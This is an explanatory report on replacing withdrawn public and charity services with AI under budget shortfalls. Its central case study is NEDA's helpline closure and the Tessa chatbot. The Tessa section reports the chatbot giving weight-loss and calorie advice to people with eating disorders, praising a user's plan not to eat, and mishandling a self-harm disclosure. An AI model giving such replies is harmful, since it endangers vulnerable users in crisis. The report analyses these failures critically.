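# Replacing withdrawn human services with AI under budget shortfalls

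## What it means to replace a withdrawn service with AI

Public bodies and charities that lose money or staff increasingly use AI for work that people used to do, such as answering helplines, taking calls about tax and benefits, reading applications and sorting emergency calls. Managers often defend the change by saying the alternative is a much longer wait or no service at all. In 2023 a US eating-disorder charity decided to close its helpline and leave a chatbot running, and in 2025 the US Social Security Administration expanded its use of an automated agent on its national phone line while its workforce shrank. Unlike customers who dislike a shop's chatbot, people who rely on a public service such as a state pension cannot switch to another provider.

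### Terms

The fallback is what a person would get without the AI, which may be the old service, a slower one, another provider, or nothing. The comparator is the alternative someone compares the AI with in a study or a decision. It should match the fallback but often does not. For example, a manager might compare a chatbot with an empty office when the fallback is a six-week wait, or a critic might compare it with a fully staffed office that no budget will pay for.

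Reach is the share of people seeking help who get any response. Suppose 100 people ring a debt advice line in a day. Staff answer 40 of them and solve the problem for 20, so reach is 40%. An AI line answers all 100, solves the problem for 15 and gives 5 callers advice that leaves them worse off. The AI line does worse than the staffed line despite its 100% reach. If the staffed line has closed, the AI line helps 15 people and harms 5, and whether that is a gain depends on how bad the harm is.

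Substitution means removing the people who did the work and using AI to do it instead. A stopgap is AI that an organisation offers for a limited time, or while people wait, with human service still to follow. A stopgap becomes substitution if nobody keeps the money and posts for the human service that was meant to follow.

Using AI to assist remaining staff is different from using it to replace a withdrawn service. New Orleans plans to have AI answer its 311 line for city services, partly to "better manage limited resources", whereas Tucson uses AI to predict which water pipes will break, which doesn't change how the city deals with residents. Both examples come from the German Marshall Fund's *AI, Get Me a Human!* (2026), an essay in favour of keeping human contact in local government.

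How far AI could replace a worker depends on the mix of tasks in the job. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of each task in 283,484 UK Civil Service job adverts current AI could do. They classed a job as a displacement role if AI could do most of nearly every task, because little would remain around which to rebuild the job. They classed it as an augmentation role if AI could do a large share of each task on average but the share varied widely, because staff could hand over some tasks and keep the rest. They stress that technical potential does not show that any employer will use AI this way.

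They also asked a language model to redesign 10,000 of these jobs. Administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, while assurance work, much of it reviewing AI output, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. These are a model's proposals and no department has carried them out, but they suggest that substitution creates checking work, which plans tend to leave out. An organisation that removes the staff along with the tasks has fewer people to do that work.

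Employers can replace staff with AI without dismissing anyone. Ledingham and colleagues found that the Civil Service advertised fewer jobs in occupations more exposed to AI from the second year after ChatGPT's release. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with about 10% fewer postings, though the data cannot establish that AI was the cause. Openly cutting staff because of AI is less common than the public debate suggests, even in customer service. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 21% of 275 service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner had reduced their human agents because of AI, by 16.7% on average.

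### Why services run short

Budget cuts are the clearest cause of withdrawal. In May 2026 New Zealand's government announced a "sinking lid" on agencies' operating budgets, more use of AI, and a target of about 55,000 core public servants by mid-2029. Ministers argued that the core service had grown from about 47,000 people to more than 65,000 between 2017 and 2023, nearly three times as fast as the labour force (New Zealand National Party, *Public service to be overhauled*, 2026). The plan removes some 8,700 posts, about 14% of headcount (Global Government Forum, *New Zealand government announces plan to cut nearly 9,000 public service jobs*, 2026).

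RNZ, the public broadcaster, read 16 official documents behind New Zealand's plan to cut public sector jobs, and its account appears in IT Brief New Zealand's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026). The minister told officials to treat a headcount of 55,000 as a starting point. Officials replied that this could worsen risks to performance and advised taking two more years. The Public Service Commissioner, Sir Brian Roche, backed the faster timetable and wrote that it would need a more aggressive approach to AI. RNZ found little detailed modelling of what the AI would cost or save. The government set the headcount first, then turned to AI to manage with fewer staff. Allen, Boston and Macaulay (2026), in *The push for a smaller public service*, call the plan a bet that AI can offset the lost posts. An election in November 2026 left the governing National Party with a path back to power, and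 The Straits Times' *Bruising election result may push New Zealand ruling party further right* (2026) lists a smaller public service among the likely policies.

AI appeals to managers with falling budgets because each extra adviser adds a salary, while an extra thousand calls to a machine may add little to the bill. But the expected savings can fail to materialize. In Policy Options, the Canadian academics Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart write that their government expected its automated payroll system, Phoenix, to save $70 million a year, but has so far spent $4.34 billion trying to fix it.

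A hiring freeze works differently, because an agency may keep its money but lose permission to recruit. A manager can still sign a software contract but cannot replace a clerk who retires. The US federal government froze most hiring in January 2025 and has since extended the freeze indefinitely. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the Social Security Administration lost 8,146 people and hired 91 during 2025.

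Demand can also exceed a service's capacity when nobody has cut the service. When the COVID-19 pandemic brought widespread layoffs, calls swamped US unemployment and benefits offices, and many states built chatbots in response, according to the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank that surveyed AI in state and local government. Chatbots suit a surge because they can answer many people at once, and agencies don't have to train extra staff for the peak and dismiss them afterwards. AI can also add to demand. *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (Casey, 2026) describes an Irish youth messaging service that now gets more referrals from chatbots. These young people arrive in greater distress, and staff need longer to calm them.

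Unfilled public-sector jobs can reflect low pay as well as a shortage of workers. In November 2023 US state and local governments had twice as many openings as hires, and in Hawaii one public-sector job in four was vacant. Idaho's head of human resources said the state would have to look to technology to do many jobs, including enrolling people in benefits. The Roosevelt Institute attributes the vacancies partly to weak wage growth. If that is right, some of them are in effect budget cuts, and higher pay should be considered as an alternative to AI.

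Rising insurance or liability costs most affect charities whose volunteers talk to people in crisis. One bad call can lead to a lawsuit, and the insurer may then raise the premium. The eating-disorder charity cited legal liability when it closed its helpline. A chatbot with fixed replies can look safer to such a charity's board because staff have approved every sentence beforehand, but people can still sue over what it tells them.

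### Four kinds of system

"AI" covers systems that work, and fail, in quite different ways.

A scripted chatbot matches keywords in a question to an answer that someone wrote in advance. Georgia built one with 30 question-and-answer pairs, which covered the great majority of residents' questions. The Roosevelt Institute reports that a similar bot in Texas has given prewritten replies more than 21 million times. The answers are consistent and usually accurate. The system fails when people describe a problem in words its designers did not expect, or have a problem that isn't on the list. They then get an irrelevant answer or none, and generally realize that the bot hasn't helped them.

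A rule-based decision system applies rules that programmers have written into code, such as rules on who qualifies for a payment and how much they owe. It treats like cases alike, so a mistake in a rule recurs in every case the rule covers. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016 and looked for welfare overpayments, wrongly identified about 450,000 people as overpaid, according to Tusikov and Haggart. The Australian government expected to save $1.7 billion but has since had to pay out $2.4 billion, according to Sinclair (2026) in *Is the NZ government sleepwalking into its own automation scandal?*

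A predictive score is an estimate, based on past records, of how likely something is. Staff use it to decide whom or what to look at first. The US Social Security Administration scores disability claims and fast-tracks those that look very likely to succeed, which experts rate among the more successful uses in government. The system favours common medical conditions because the records hold many examples of them. The harm from a wrong score is easy to miss, because a claim just waits longer or an inspector goes to a different site. Tusikov and Haggart attribute three deaths from listeria in Canada in 2024 to the food inspection agency's reliance on an algorithm and bad data to choose which plants to inspect.

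Because a language model composes new text from patterns in its training text, it can answer questions its designers did not foresee, but nobody has checked its answer before the user reads it. When journalists asked New York City's chatbot for businesses whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, it said yes, although this is illegal. Today's models are much stronger than the one behind that pilot, so such errors should be rarer. But a wrong answer is as fluent as a right one, and someone who asked because they did not know the rule will struggle to spot it.

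Some agencies use language models to draft decisions as well as to talk with people. Nevada set out to build a tool that would transcribe hearings in a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals, summarise the evidence and recommend an outcome for a person to approve or override. In Canada, the immigration department acknowledged using generative AI in refusing an application for permanent residence. The tool had invented the applicant's job duties, and the department refused her application because they did not match her claimed experience. The department says its tools only summarise and draft, and rates that use as low risk. Tusikov and Haggart reply that the rating means little if an officer bases a decision on a false summary. Their objection depends on how well people check a machine's output, and on automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without enough checking.

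The reorganisation that accompanies an AI system can also cause harm. Quebec's 2025 overhaul of social assistance introduced algorithms to help determine eligibility and abolished the role of the agents who had followed each client's file from start to finish. One man killed himself after staff wrongly told him that he did not qualify. A person made that mistake, and no agent who knew his file was left to catch it. More routinely, automation shifts work to the public, who enter their own details and scan their own documents, tasks a caseworker once helped them with. This adds to the administrative burden, meaning the time, paperwork and stress of getting or keeping a benefit.

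### How common the pattern is

GAO found that 22 major US federal agencies had about 256,000 (11.3%) fewer employees in January 2026 than at the end of 2024. The Treasury, which includes the tax service, shrank by 26.1% and Social Security by 13.7%. Some 83% of those who left had retired or resigned, and only about 2% were formally laid off, so the gaps opened largely where people chose to leave. Canada plans to cut 28,000 federal jobs by 2029 while "deploying AI at scale".

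The number of AI projects has increased over the same period. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). It reports a 105% rise over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) starts from a higher 2024 total and reports a 69% rise. Agencies report these uses themselves, and many are for back-office work. The totals do not show how many projects took over work from a person.

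Surveys of workers give a better idea of what the AI is doing. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. Of these, 74% had used some form of AI at work. Much of that use started with individuals. In the EU, 65% used generative AI, while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI; in the UK, the figures were 55% and 36%. People mostly used it for emails, documents and reports, and direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession. The respondents came from an online panel and may be keener on technology than their colleagues, so the survey probably overstates use.

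Charities show a similar pattern of heavy but loosely organised AI use. The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026 drew 807 responses from UK charities. Of these, 79% were using AI and 63% were struggling with squeezed finances, according to the report compilers' summary in The Wheel's *New Publication* (2026). The summary suggests that AI is "potentially helping to plug gaps in capacity", chiefly in administration and project management. Charity Excellence's *Future Charity Report April 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 220 UK respondents, describes most AI use in charities as informal, "quiet" and without clear governance.

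For *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI and technology leaders at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations. These organisations used AI for routine and analytical work and kept people in charge of consequential tasks. Staff who used AI on their own initiative seldom changed how the organisation worked, because data was scattered, expertise was scarce and outside vendors controlled the tools. Eleven of the 15 worked for environmental groups, so the interviews are weak evidence about helplines.

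Workers choosing to use AI for help is much better documented than AI replacing workers, but the first can lead to the second. If a team relies on a tool its employer never approved, it can lose two members without an obvious drop in output, and the tool then does work that nobody decided to give it.

### Two questions to ask of any replacement

Whether AI gives people something better than they would otherwise get depends on the alternative, which the people proposing the AI often help decide. New Zealand's ministers, for example, chose the staffing limit of 55,000. An agency bound by that limit may truthfully say that it has no staff for a phone line, but the government cannot treat the shortage as outside its control, because it set the limit.

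Replacing a staffed office with AI removes many of the people who would notice when the service goes wrong. Clerks hear complaints and see the same mistake recur, and some know the rules well enough to recognise it. With fewer clerks, errors have to be caught through records, tests and outside checks, which are currently patchy. US agencies must document matters such as testing, monitoring and appeals for AI uses that form the main basis of important decisions. Brookings found that more than 85% of such uses already in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information. Among the UK charities in the 2026 survey, 44% were taking no action to manage the risks of AI, according to Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities' AI adoption continues* (2026), and only 36% of small charities had an AI policy. Users can't be relied on to report errors, since a caller who hears a confident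 wrong answer about a benefit may never apply.

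## Finding out why a service is ending: the eating-disorder helpline

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest US non-profit concerned with eating disorders, closed its helpline, intending to keep a chatbot running. Its managers, its workers and the chatbot's developers all gave public accounts of what happened, and its tax returns are public. The case therefore shows how an outsider can find out why a human service is ending and whether it had to end.

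### The helpline before it closed

NEDA launched the helpline in 1999. People could phone, text or chat online with volunteers, many of whom had recovered from an eating disorder. The volunteers listened and pointed people towards treatment. Five or six paid staff and two supervisors ran the helpline with 90 to 165 volunteers at a time, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. The paid staff trained the volunteers and took over conversations in an emergency.

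The helpline received 69,718 requests for help in 2022, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*. News reports often reported this as nearly 70,000 people, but volunteers described many repeat users, so the number of people was probably lower. Abbie Harper, one of the paid staff, wrote in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that contacts had risen 107% since the COVID-19 pandemic began, and that those involving suicide, self-harm or child protection had nearly tripled.

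The helpline could not keep up with demand. NEDA said it could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and that replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. Staff told reporters they were burning out and turnover was rising. But the service was cheap for its size. In its 2021 tax return, NEDA reported spending $834,246 on the helpline, 23% of its total expenses, and receiving more than 60,000 requests, or about $14 per request.

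### NEDA's reasons and the union vote

On 31 March 2023 NEDA told the helpline's staff that it would lay them off in June. In an email to volunteers that day, it gave legal risk as a main reason. More callers were in crisis, and NEDA wrote that it now counted as a mandated reporter, legally required to report matters such as suspected child abuse. This had changed its training and daily work and was "driving up our insurance premiums". NEDA described itself as a referral and information service, not a crisis line. A vice president, Lauren Smolar, said that the volunteers had no crisis training and that the long waits were unacceptable.

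Other explanations followed. In May a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the internet had made a phone helpline outdated. The chief executive, Liz Thompson, told VentureBeat that NEDA had business reasons for the closure and had been evaluating it for three years. These explanations could all be true, but an outsider would need the insurer's premium notices and the papers from the three-year evaluation to test them.

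The workers pointed to the timing of the layoffs. In 2022 they had petitioned managers for adequate staffing, continuing training and chances of promotion, and Harper writes that they did not ask for more money. Around Thanksgiving they asked NEDA to recognise their union, and it refused. They won an election on 17 March 2023, and the result became official on 27 March, four days before the layoffs. NEDA denied any connection. The workers filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, alleging retaliation and a refusal to bargain.

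The board never settled the question. Meisenzahl (2023) reports in The American Prospect that the workers negotiated severance pay instead of pursuing the case. Their organiser feared that they would get nothing if they lost, and that if they won, NEDA would take them back and then dismiss them lawfully. The timing is good reason for suspicion but cannot show what the managers would have done without a union. Managers rarely plan a closure in four days, and NEDA's managers had known about the union drive for four months. They could have worried about liability for years and still have acted when they did because of the union.

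It is easier to establish whether NEDA considered alternatives to closing the helpline. Both sides agreed that the helpline was overloaded. The workers had proposed more staff and better training to fix this, and NEDA did not give the cost of those changes in its public explanations.

NEDA also changed its account of what the chatbot, called Tessa, was for. On the call with staff, the chair of its board spoke of "a transition to Tessa", and the email to volunteers promised a "fully automated resource". By late May NEDA insisted that Tessa was not a replacement. On 7 June Thompson said that people had conflated two separate decisions. If they were separate, NEDA needed a reason for closing the helpline other than the existence of a chatbot.

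### What Tessa was built to do

Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis and C. Barr Taylor of Stanford University began building Tessa in 2018 with money from NEDA. Tessa delivered Body Positive, a prevention course based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The course had an introduction and eight short conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and critical comments. It adapted an older online programme that worked better when a human moderator encouraged the users. Because moderators cost money, the researchers tried to automate some of that encouragement.

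The course was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. The developers' screening survey excluded women who already appeared to be ill and gave them details of NEDA's treatment directory and helpline. The researchers therefore relied on the helpline to look after women for whom Tessa was unsuitable.

The researchers tested the course in a randomised trial with about 700 volunteers. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* describes them as American women at risk of an eating disorder, with a mean age of 21. Those who used Tessa had significantly greater reductions in concern about their weight and shape than a control group, at both three and six months. This is good evidence for a prevention course, but the researchers did not test whether Tessa could help someone who was already ill, in crisis or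 looking for treatment, as many of the helpline's users were. Fitzsimmons-Craft herself told reporters that Tessa was not a listening ear in the way the helpline had been.

The developers had also published a study of Tessa's failures before NEDA announced the closure. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. The most common problem was that Tessa could not respond sensibly to unexpected replies. When it asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa gave a scripted reply that it was "awesome" she could recognise such a moment. Another user, asked to set a small goal for healthy eating, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa invited her to pat herself on the back.

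The researchers replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and chose between replies using software that detects whether a comment is positive or negative. After 10 March 2020 they reviewed another 26,305 lines of comments and found only minor errors. Some repairs were partial. For example, the new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question but did not address the plan to stop eating. Chan and colleagues did not measure whether the changes made the course more effective or how closely their reviewers agreed on what counted as a problem.

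They recommended reviewing transcripts regularly even after a program is finished, because any later change can introduce new faults. Reading the transcripts took little time, at most 60 hours in total for seven reviewers over six months, not counting meetings and repairs.

### How a scripted program came to give diet advice

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. A company called Cass, formerly X2AI, ran it free of charge on its own platform. Later that year Cass upgraded its systems and added what it called an enhanced question-and-answer feature, which used generative AI, so Tessa could compose answers that nobody had written or approved. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting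 advice* (2023). Both statements can be true if the contract allowed Cass to upgrade the software without asking NEDA.

NEDA had at least one warning about Tessa's advice. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating-disorder charity in Massachusetts. Tessa had urged her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over chips, which is poor advice for people who already divide food into good and bad. The wording was quickly removed. Rauws said that it came from a prewritten script, not generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said that her team, which had developed Tessa, did not write it, and nobody has publicly identified who did.

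Rauws also described a similar incident in early 2023, which he did attribute to the generative feature. He said NEDA had reported an answer outside its guidelines and Cass had fixed it at once. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA saw a faulty generated answer months before the public failure. In late May, NEDA's spokesperson was still telling reporters that Tessa could not go off script.

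The scripted parts were not safe for people in crisis either. A Gizmodo reporter typed "I hate my body" and got no response. When the reporter mentioned thoughts of self-harm, Tessa asked about suicidal thoughts. Instead of answering, the reporter asked why Tessa had not responded to earlier messages. Tessa treated this as a denial, replied "That is good to hear" and started the conversation again. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues from the earlier transcripts that Tessa had never been truly rule-based, because Cass's platform already used AI to judge the tone of users' comments.

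On Monday 29 May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa. She asked whether she could lose weight safely without setting off her illness, according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*. Tessa said yes and recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. It also suggested buying calipers to measure body fat, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. A doctor might give much of this advice to a healthy adult, but dieting is a serious risk for someone with an eating disorder.

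*National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA first called Maxwell's account a lie on social media, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar advice when she asked Tessa the questions her patients ask. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May.

Thompson told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% the week before and that people had been trying to trick the program. She said that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, were off-message. That percentage is a poor measure of the danger, because staff wrote most of the messages in a scripted course in advance, and those messages cannot go off-message. The useful figure would be how often Tessa gave diet advice to people who asked about food or weight. Maxwell and Conason both got such advice by asking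 ordinary questions.

A current language model would probably answer Maxwell's question better, but it wouldn't fix NEDA's failure to control the program. The supplier could change how Tessa worked after the trial, and nobody had to test the new version before people with eating disorders used it.

### What NEDA offered afterwards

NEDA had stopped taking phone calls by late May, and it ended the online chat on 1 June as planned, two days after it removed Tessa. In a statement published in *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (Harper, 2023), the workers objected that NEDA had closed the helpline without any tested support in place. Crisis Text Line, a separate charity, still took texts under an existing contract with NEDA. The National Alliance for Eating Disorders, which runs its own helpline, took a record number of calls that summer, though a staff member could not say whether the closure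 was the cause.

NEDA told Upworthy Science that Tessa would return once it was sure the program would follow its rules as designed. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (2025), Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no public service had used Tessa since. NEDA's *Get Help* page directs people who want to talk to someone to helplines run by other charities, and people in crisis to Crisis Text Line or 988, the national suicide and crisis line. In early 2026 NEDA's home page offered a screening questionnaire, a treatment directory, webinars and guides, but no helpline or chatbot. NEDA reported more than 110,000 completed screenings in 2024, down from more than 178,000 in 2021. The University of North Carolina's guide for students and staff, *National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA)*, still says that the helpline has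 gone and directs them to the National Alliance's phone line.

NEDA's users therefore had to fall back on helplines run by other organizations, such as ANAD's *Eating Disorders Helpline*, which keep weekday hours. ANAD, a charity that relies on volunteers, also emails people details of treatment providers and asks them to allow 7 to 10 business days. NEDA had called a wait of 6 to 11 days unacceptable, but some of the people it now refers elsewhere may wait about as long.

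### Chatbots for people already waiting for treatment

Researchers in Australia have built ED ESSI, a chatbot for people with eating disorders to use while they are on a clinic's waiting list. Its single 30-minute session covers the effects of starvation, the cycle that keeps an eating disorder going, and regular eating. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes how psychologists and people who had recovered helped design it. They judged prewritten replies the safest choice.

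Sharp and colleagues randomised 60 people aged 16 or over on waiting lists at outpatient clinics. Half used ED ESSI and half received links to information sheets on the same subjects. Each took about 30 minutes. Over three months the average score on a symptom questionnaire running from 0 to 6 fell from 4.0 to 3.1 in the chatbot group and from 4.0 to 3.7 in the control group. The chatbot group also improved more in anxiety and daily functioning. Changes in depression and stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

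By three months, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment, against 21 of the 30 in the control group, although the clinics had offered everyone an appointment. If one fewer chatbot user had started, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial was also limited because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. About half of each group had begun treatment after one month, so the later scores also reflect treatment by psychologists. The researchers excluded patients whom a doctor had judged to be at high medical or psychiatric risk, a group that might have included many of the people in crisis who contacted NEDA's helpline.

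A related chatbot, JEM, gives information and short exercises about body image to people who may never seek treatment. It also follows fixed rules. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of users to report on its first six months of public use in the two countries. The survey cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

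The table compares Tessa as its developers tested it, Tessa as people met it in 2023, and ED ESSI.

| | Tessa as tested | Tessa in May 2023 | ED ESSI as tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Young women at risk of an eating disorder | Any visitor to NEDA's website | Patients on waiting lists, excluding those at high risk |
| Task | Prevention course | Prevention course and open questions | One session before treatment |
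| Replies | Prewritten, with AI to judge tone | Prewritten and generated | Prewritten |
| Human help | NEDA's helpline for people who seemed ill | Crisis Text Line and a helpline about to close | Clinic appointment, and alerts to staff about risk |

### Questions for an outsider to ask

When a charity says it can no longer afford its helpline, an auditor or funder should first ask what money is missing. NEDA's revenue fell from $5.8 million in 2019 to $3.1 million in 2020, according to ProPublica's *National Eating Disorders Association*, which collects the charity's tax filings. It ran deficits of $1.18 million in 2020, $465,000 in 2021 and $264,000 in 2022. The helpline cost more in 2021 than that year's deficit, so closing it would have eliminated the deficit, but a smaller cut might have done so too.

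NEDA's later accounts don't show whether it could have kept the helpline. In 2023 it had a surplus of $1.84 million, more than twice the helpline's cost in 2021. In 2024 its revenue dropped to $1.88 million, and running the helpline at its 2021 cost would have used 44% of that. NEDA's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) says the organization cut its staff significantly that year and began strengthening its digital services. The accounts also don't show how much of the drop in revenue was due to the closure and the scandal over Tessa.

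Some figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them. NEDA's net assets were minus $1.75 million at the end of 2022, about $2.5 million lower than that year's deficit accounts for. In 2023 net assets rose by about $2.8 million more than that year's surplus accounts for, which reversed the entire unexplained drop. The drop looks more like an accounting entry than money spent, and the treasurer could explain it in a few minutes. An outsider who saw only the 2022 balance might wrongly conclude that the charity was about to collapse.

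The shortfall may also come from a cost other than wages. NEDA said its problem was liability, so the useful numbers are the rise in insurance premiums, the cost of training volunteers to handle a crisis, and what another insurer would charge. Closing a helpline reduces the charity's legal risk because its staff no longer hear about suicide or abuse, but the people who would have called are still at risk.

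An outsider should then ask which cheaper human options the managers costed. NEDA might have shortened the helpline's hours, limited it to information and referrals, or passed callers in crisis to 988. It might also have offered its trained volunteers to another charity. ANAD still recruits helpline volunteers in 2026, so at least one charity can run such a service, though perhaps with fewer callers or a different insurer. Faith Fischetti, a NEDA volunteer, suggested keeping the human helpline and using a chatbot around the clock to screen people and direct those in crisis to a hotline. Any of these options might have proved too expensive or too risky, but a board cannot honestly say that the only alternative to the chatbot was nothing unless it has costed them and can show the figures.

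Managers should also know what the tool was tested for, on whom, and in which version. NEDA could cite a randomised trial, but it tested a prevention course for people who were not ill, and Cass had since changed the program. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of every change and to retest the program before the public uses it. The developers spent 60 hours reading transcripts, about a week and a half of one person's work, which even a charity in deficit could have afforded.

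## Choosing what to compare the AI with

Managers who have ruled out every human option usually defend an AI replacement by saying it is better than nothing. Many people who need help say the same about the AI tools they already use. The argument can be sound only if the people making it are right about what would happen without the AI.

### The argument in full

The strongest version has four premises.

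1. Without the AI, people who need help would get none.
2. The organisation cannot change that soon enough to matter to them.
3. Offering the AI takes nothing from them, because they can still use any other help that exists now or comes later.
4. On average, people who use the AI end up better off than people who get no help.

If all four are true, the organisation should offer the AI, even if it is much worse than a trained adviser. Refusing to use it will not provide an adviser, and it will harm the people who needed help that night.

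Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and used chatbots such as ChatGPT for support. Some would have preferred a well-trained therapist but faced long waits. The median UK wait between referral and a second contact with a service is 45 days, and one patient in ten waits 251 days or more. The researchers judged it rational for people in that position to use an imperfect system. Interviewees used chatbots for everyday worries and intrusive thoughts but thought them inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts.

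All 20 had chosen to use a chatbot, and they judged its limits partly by what they had learned in therapy. One said that only people who had been in therapy should consult ChatGPT. When a chatbot replaces a helpline, some of the people who turn to it will never have had therapy.

### What people would do without the AI

A 45-day wait is a bad alternative, but it isn't the same as having no service. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that a chatbot's effect depends on what its users would otherwise have done. In one experiment Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking with the language model GPT-3, chatting with a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while watching YouTube and sitting with their thoughts did not reduce it. The researchers did not test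 time with friends or family, which might have reduced loneliness more.

The choice of comparator also affects trials of treatment. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts trained for mental health care, users' symptoms improved significantly more over four weeks than those of people on a waiting list. Critics objected that being on a waiting list can make people worse, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. Tappin accepts the criticism but points out that for some people the real alternative is months of waiting, and for them the trial used the right comparator.

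People who want information have more alternatives. Someone whose benefits advice line has closed can still search the web or ask a free general chatbot, so an agency's own AI adds something only if it does better than those. In two experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but did no better than people who searched the internet themselves.

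The fallback also differs between callers. One person may have a daughter who can fill in the form, and another may have nobody. NEDA's users could ring other charities' helplines, though only at certain hours. A manager can ask callers where else they would go, or check what people did when the line was down. These answers go out of date as widespread use of AI changes the alternatives. Tappin gives the example of a friend who might once have taken your call but is now busy talking to a chatbot.

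### Shortages that someone chose

Even if callers would otherwise get nothing, the organisation may have caused the shortage itself, as New Zealand's government did by limiting public service jobs. It would then be using a shortage it created to justify the AI.

Callers need help whoever caused the shortage, which is a good reason to offer the AI once the phone line has closed but doesn't justify closing it. The organisation has made two decisions, and each needs its own comparison. An auditor should compare the AI with the service the organisation gave up to judge the closure, and with whatever callers now have to judge whether to switch the AI on afterwards. A charity that has lost its only grant may face only the second decision, whereas a finance ministry usually makes both.

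### Local care and best care in the HIV trials

Medical researchers argued over a similar problem in the 1990s. By 1994 a trial had shown that a long course of the drug zidovudine, or AZT, cut transmission of HIV from mother to child by about two-thirds. The course cost about $800, according to The New York Review of Books, and the countries that most needed it spent less than $25 a year per person on health care. Researchers wanted to know whether a much shorter and cheaper course would work. Most tested it against a placebo in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, although they could have tested it against the long course.

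In September 1997 two doctors at the campaign group Public Citizen, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, attacked 15 of these studies as unethical, according to Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard*. Lurie had warned the US government that as many as 1,002 babies would die of needless infections in nine trials it funded. The directors of the two US health agencies behind the trials replied that women at the sites received no preventive treatment anyway, so a placebo took nothing from them. They also said that comparing the short course with existing care would give the quickest reliable answer. The defenders' strongest point, recorded in *The Politics of Risk*, was that refusing to do such research harms poor people by depriving them of achievable but less than ideal improvements.

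This defence relied on the local standard of care, meaning whatever patients in a place normally get. In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, an editorial published alongside the Public Citizen article, Angell replied that the control group was entitled to the best treatment known anywhere. She compared the defence with the excuse that the men in the Tuskegee study would probably not have been treated anyway. In that study, US government researchers watched 412 poor Black men with syphilis go untreated for decades, even after penicillin became available.

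Landes (2005), in *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research*, makes two further objections. First, supporters of the trials argued only that local conditions made the long course unnecessary for the control group, not that the researchers could not afford to provide it. Second, Landes argues that international lenders had helped create the scarcity by requiring economic reforms that eroded health services in indebted countries.

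Later events gave each side some support. The cheap short courses came into use and had notable successes, as the defenders had hoped. But Landes cites estimates from 2003 that only 1% to 35% of people in developing countries could get preventive care, while the best treatment in rich countries had reduced transmission to about 1%.

The main rule on comparators is in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), a code of ethics for medical research that the association has revised many times. At the time of the trials, it entitled every patient in a study, including the control group, to the "best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method". In 2000 the association made the rule more explicit by allowing placebos only where no proven treatment existed. *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials* describes the objections that followed and a 2002 note that widened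 the exceptions. The 2024 version still makes the best proven treatment the normal comparator, but permits a weaker one if there are compelling scientific reasons and participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm.

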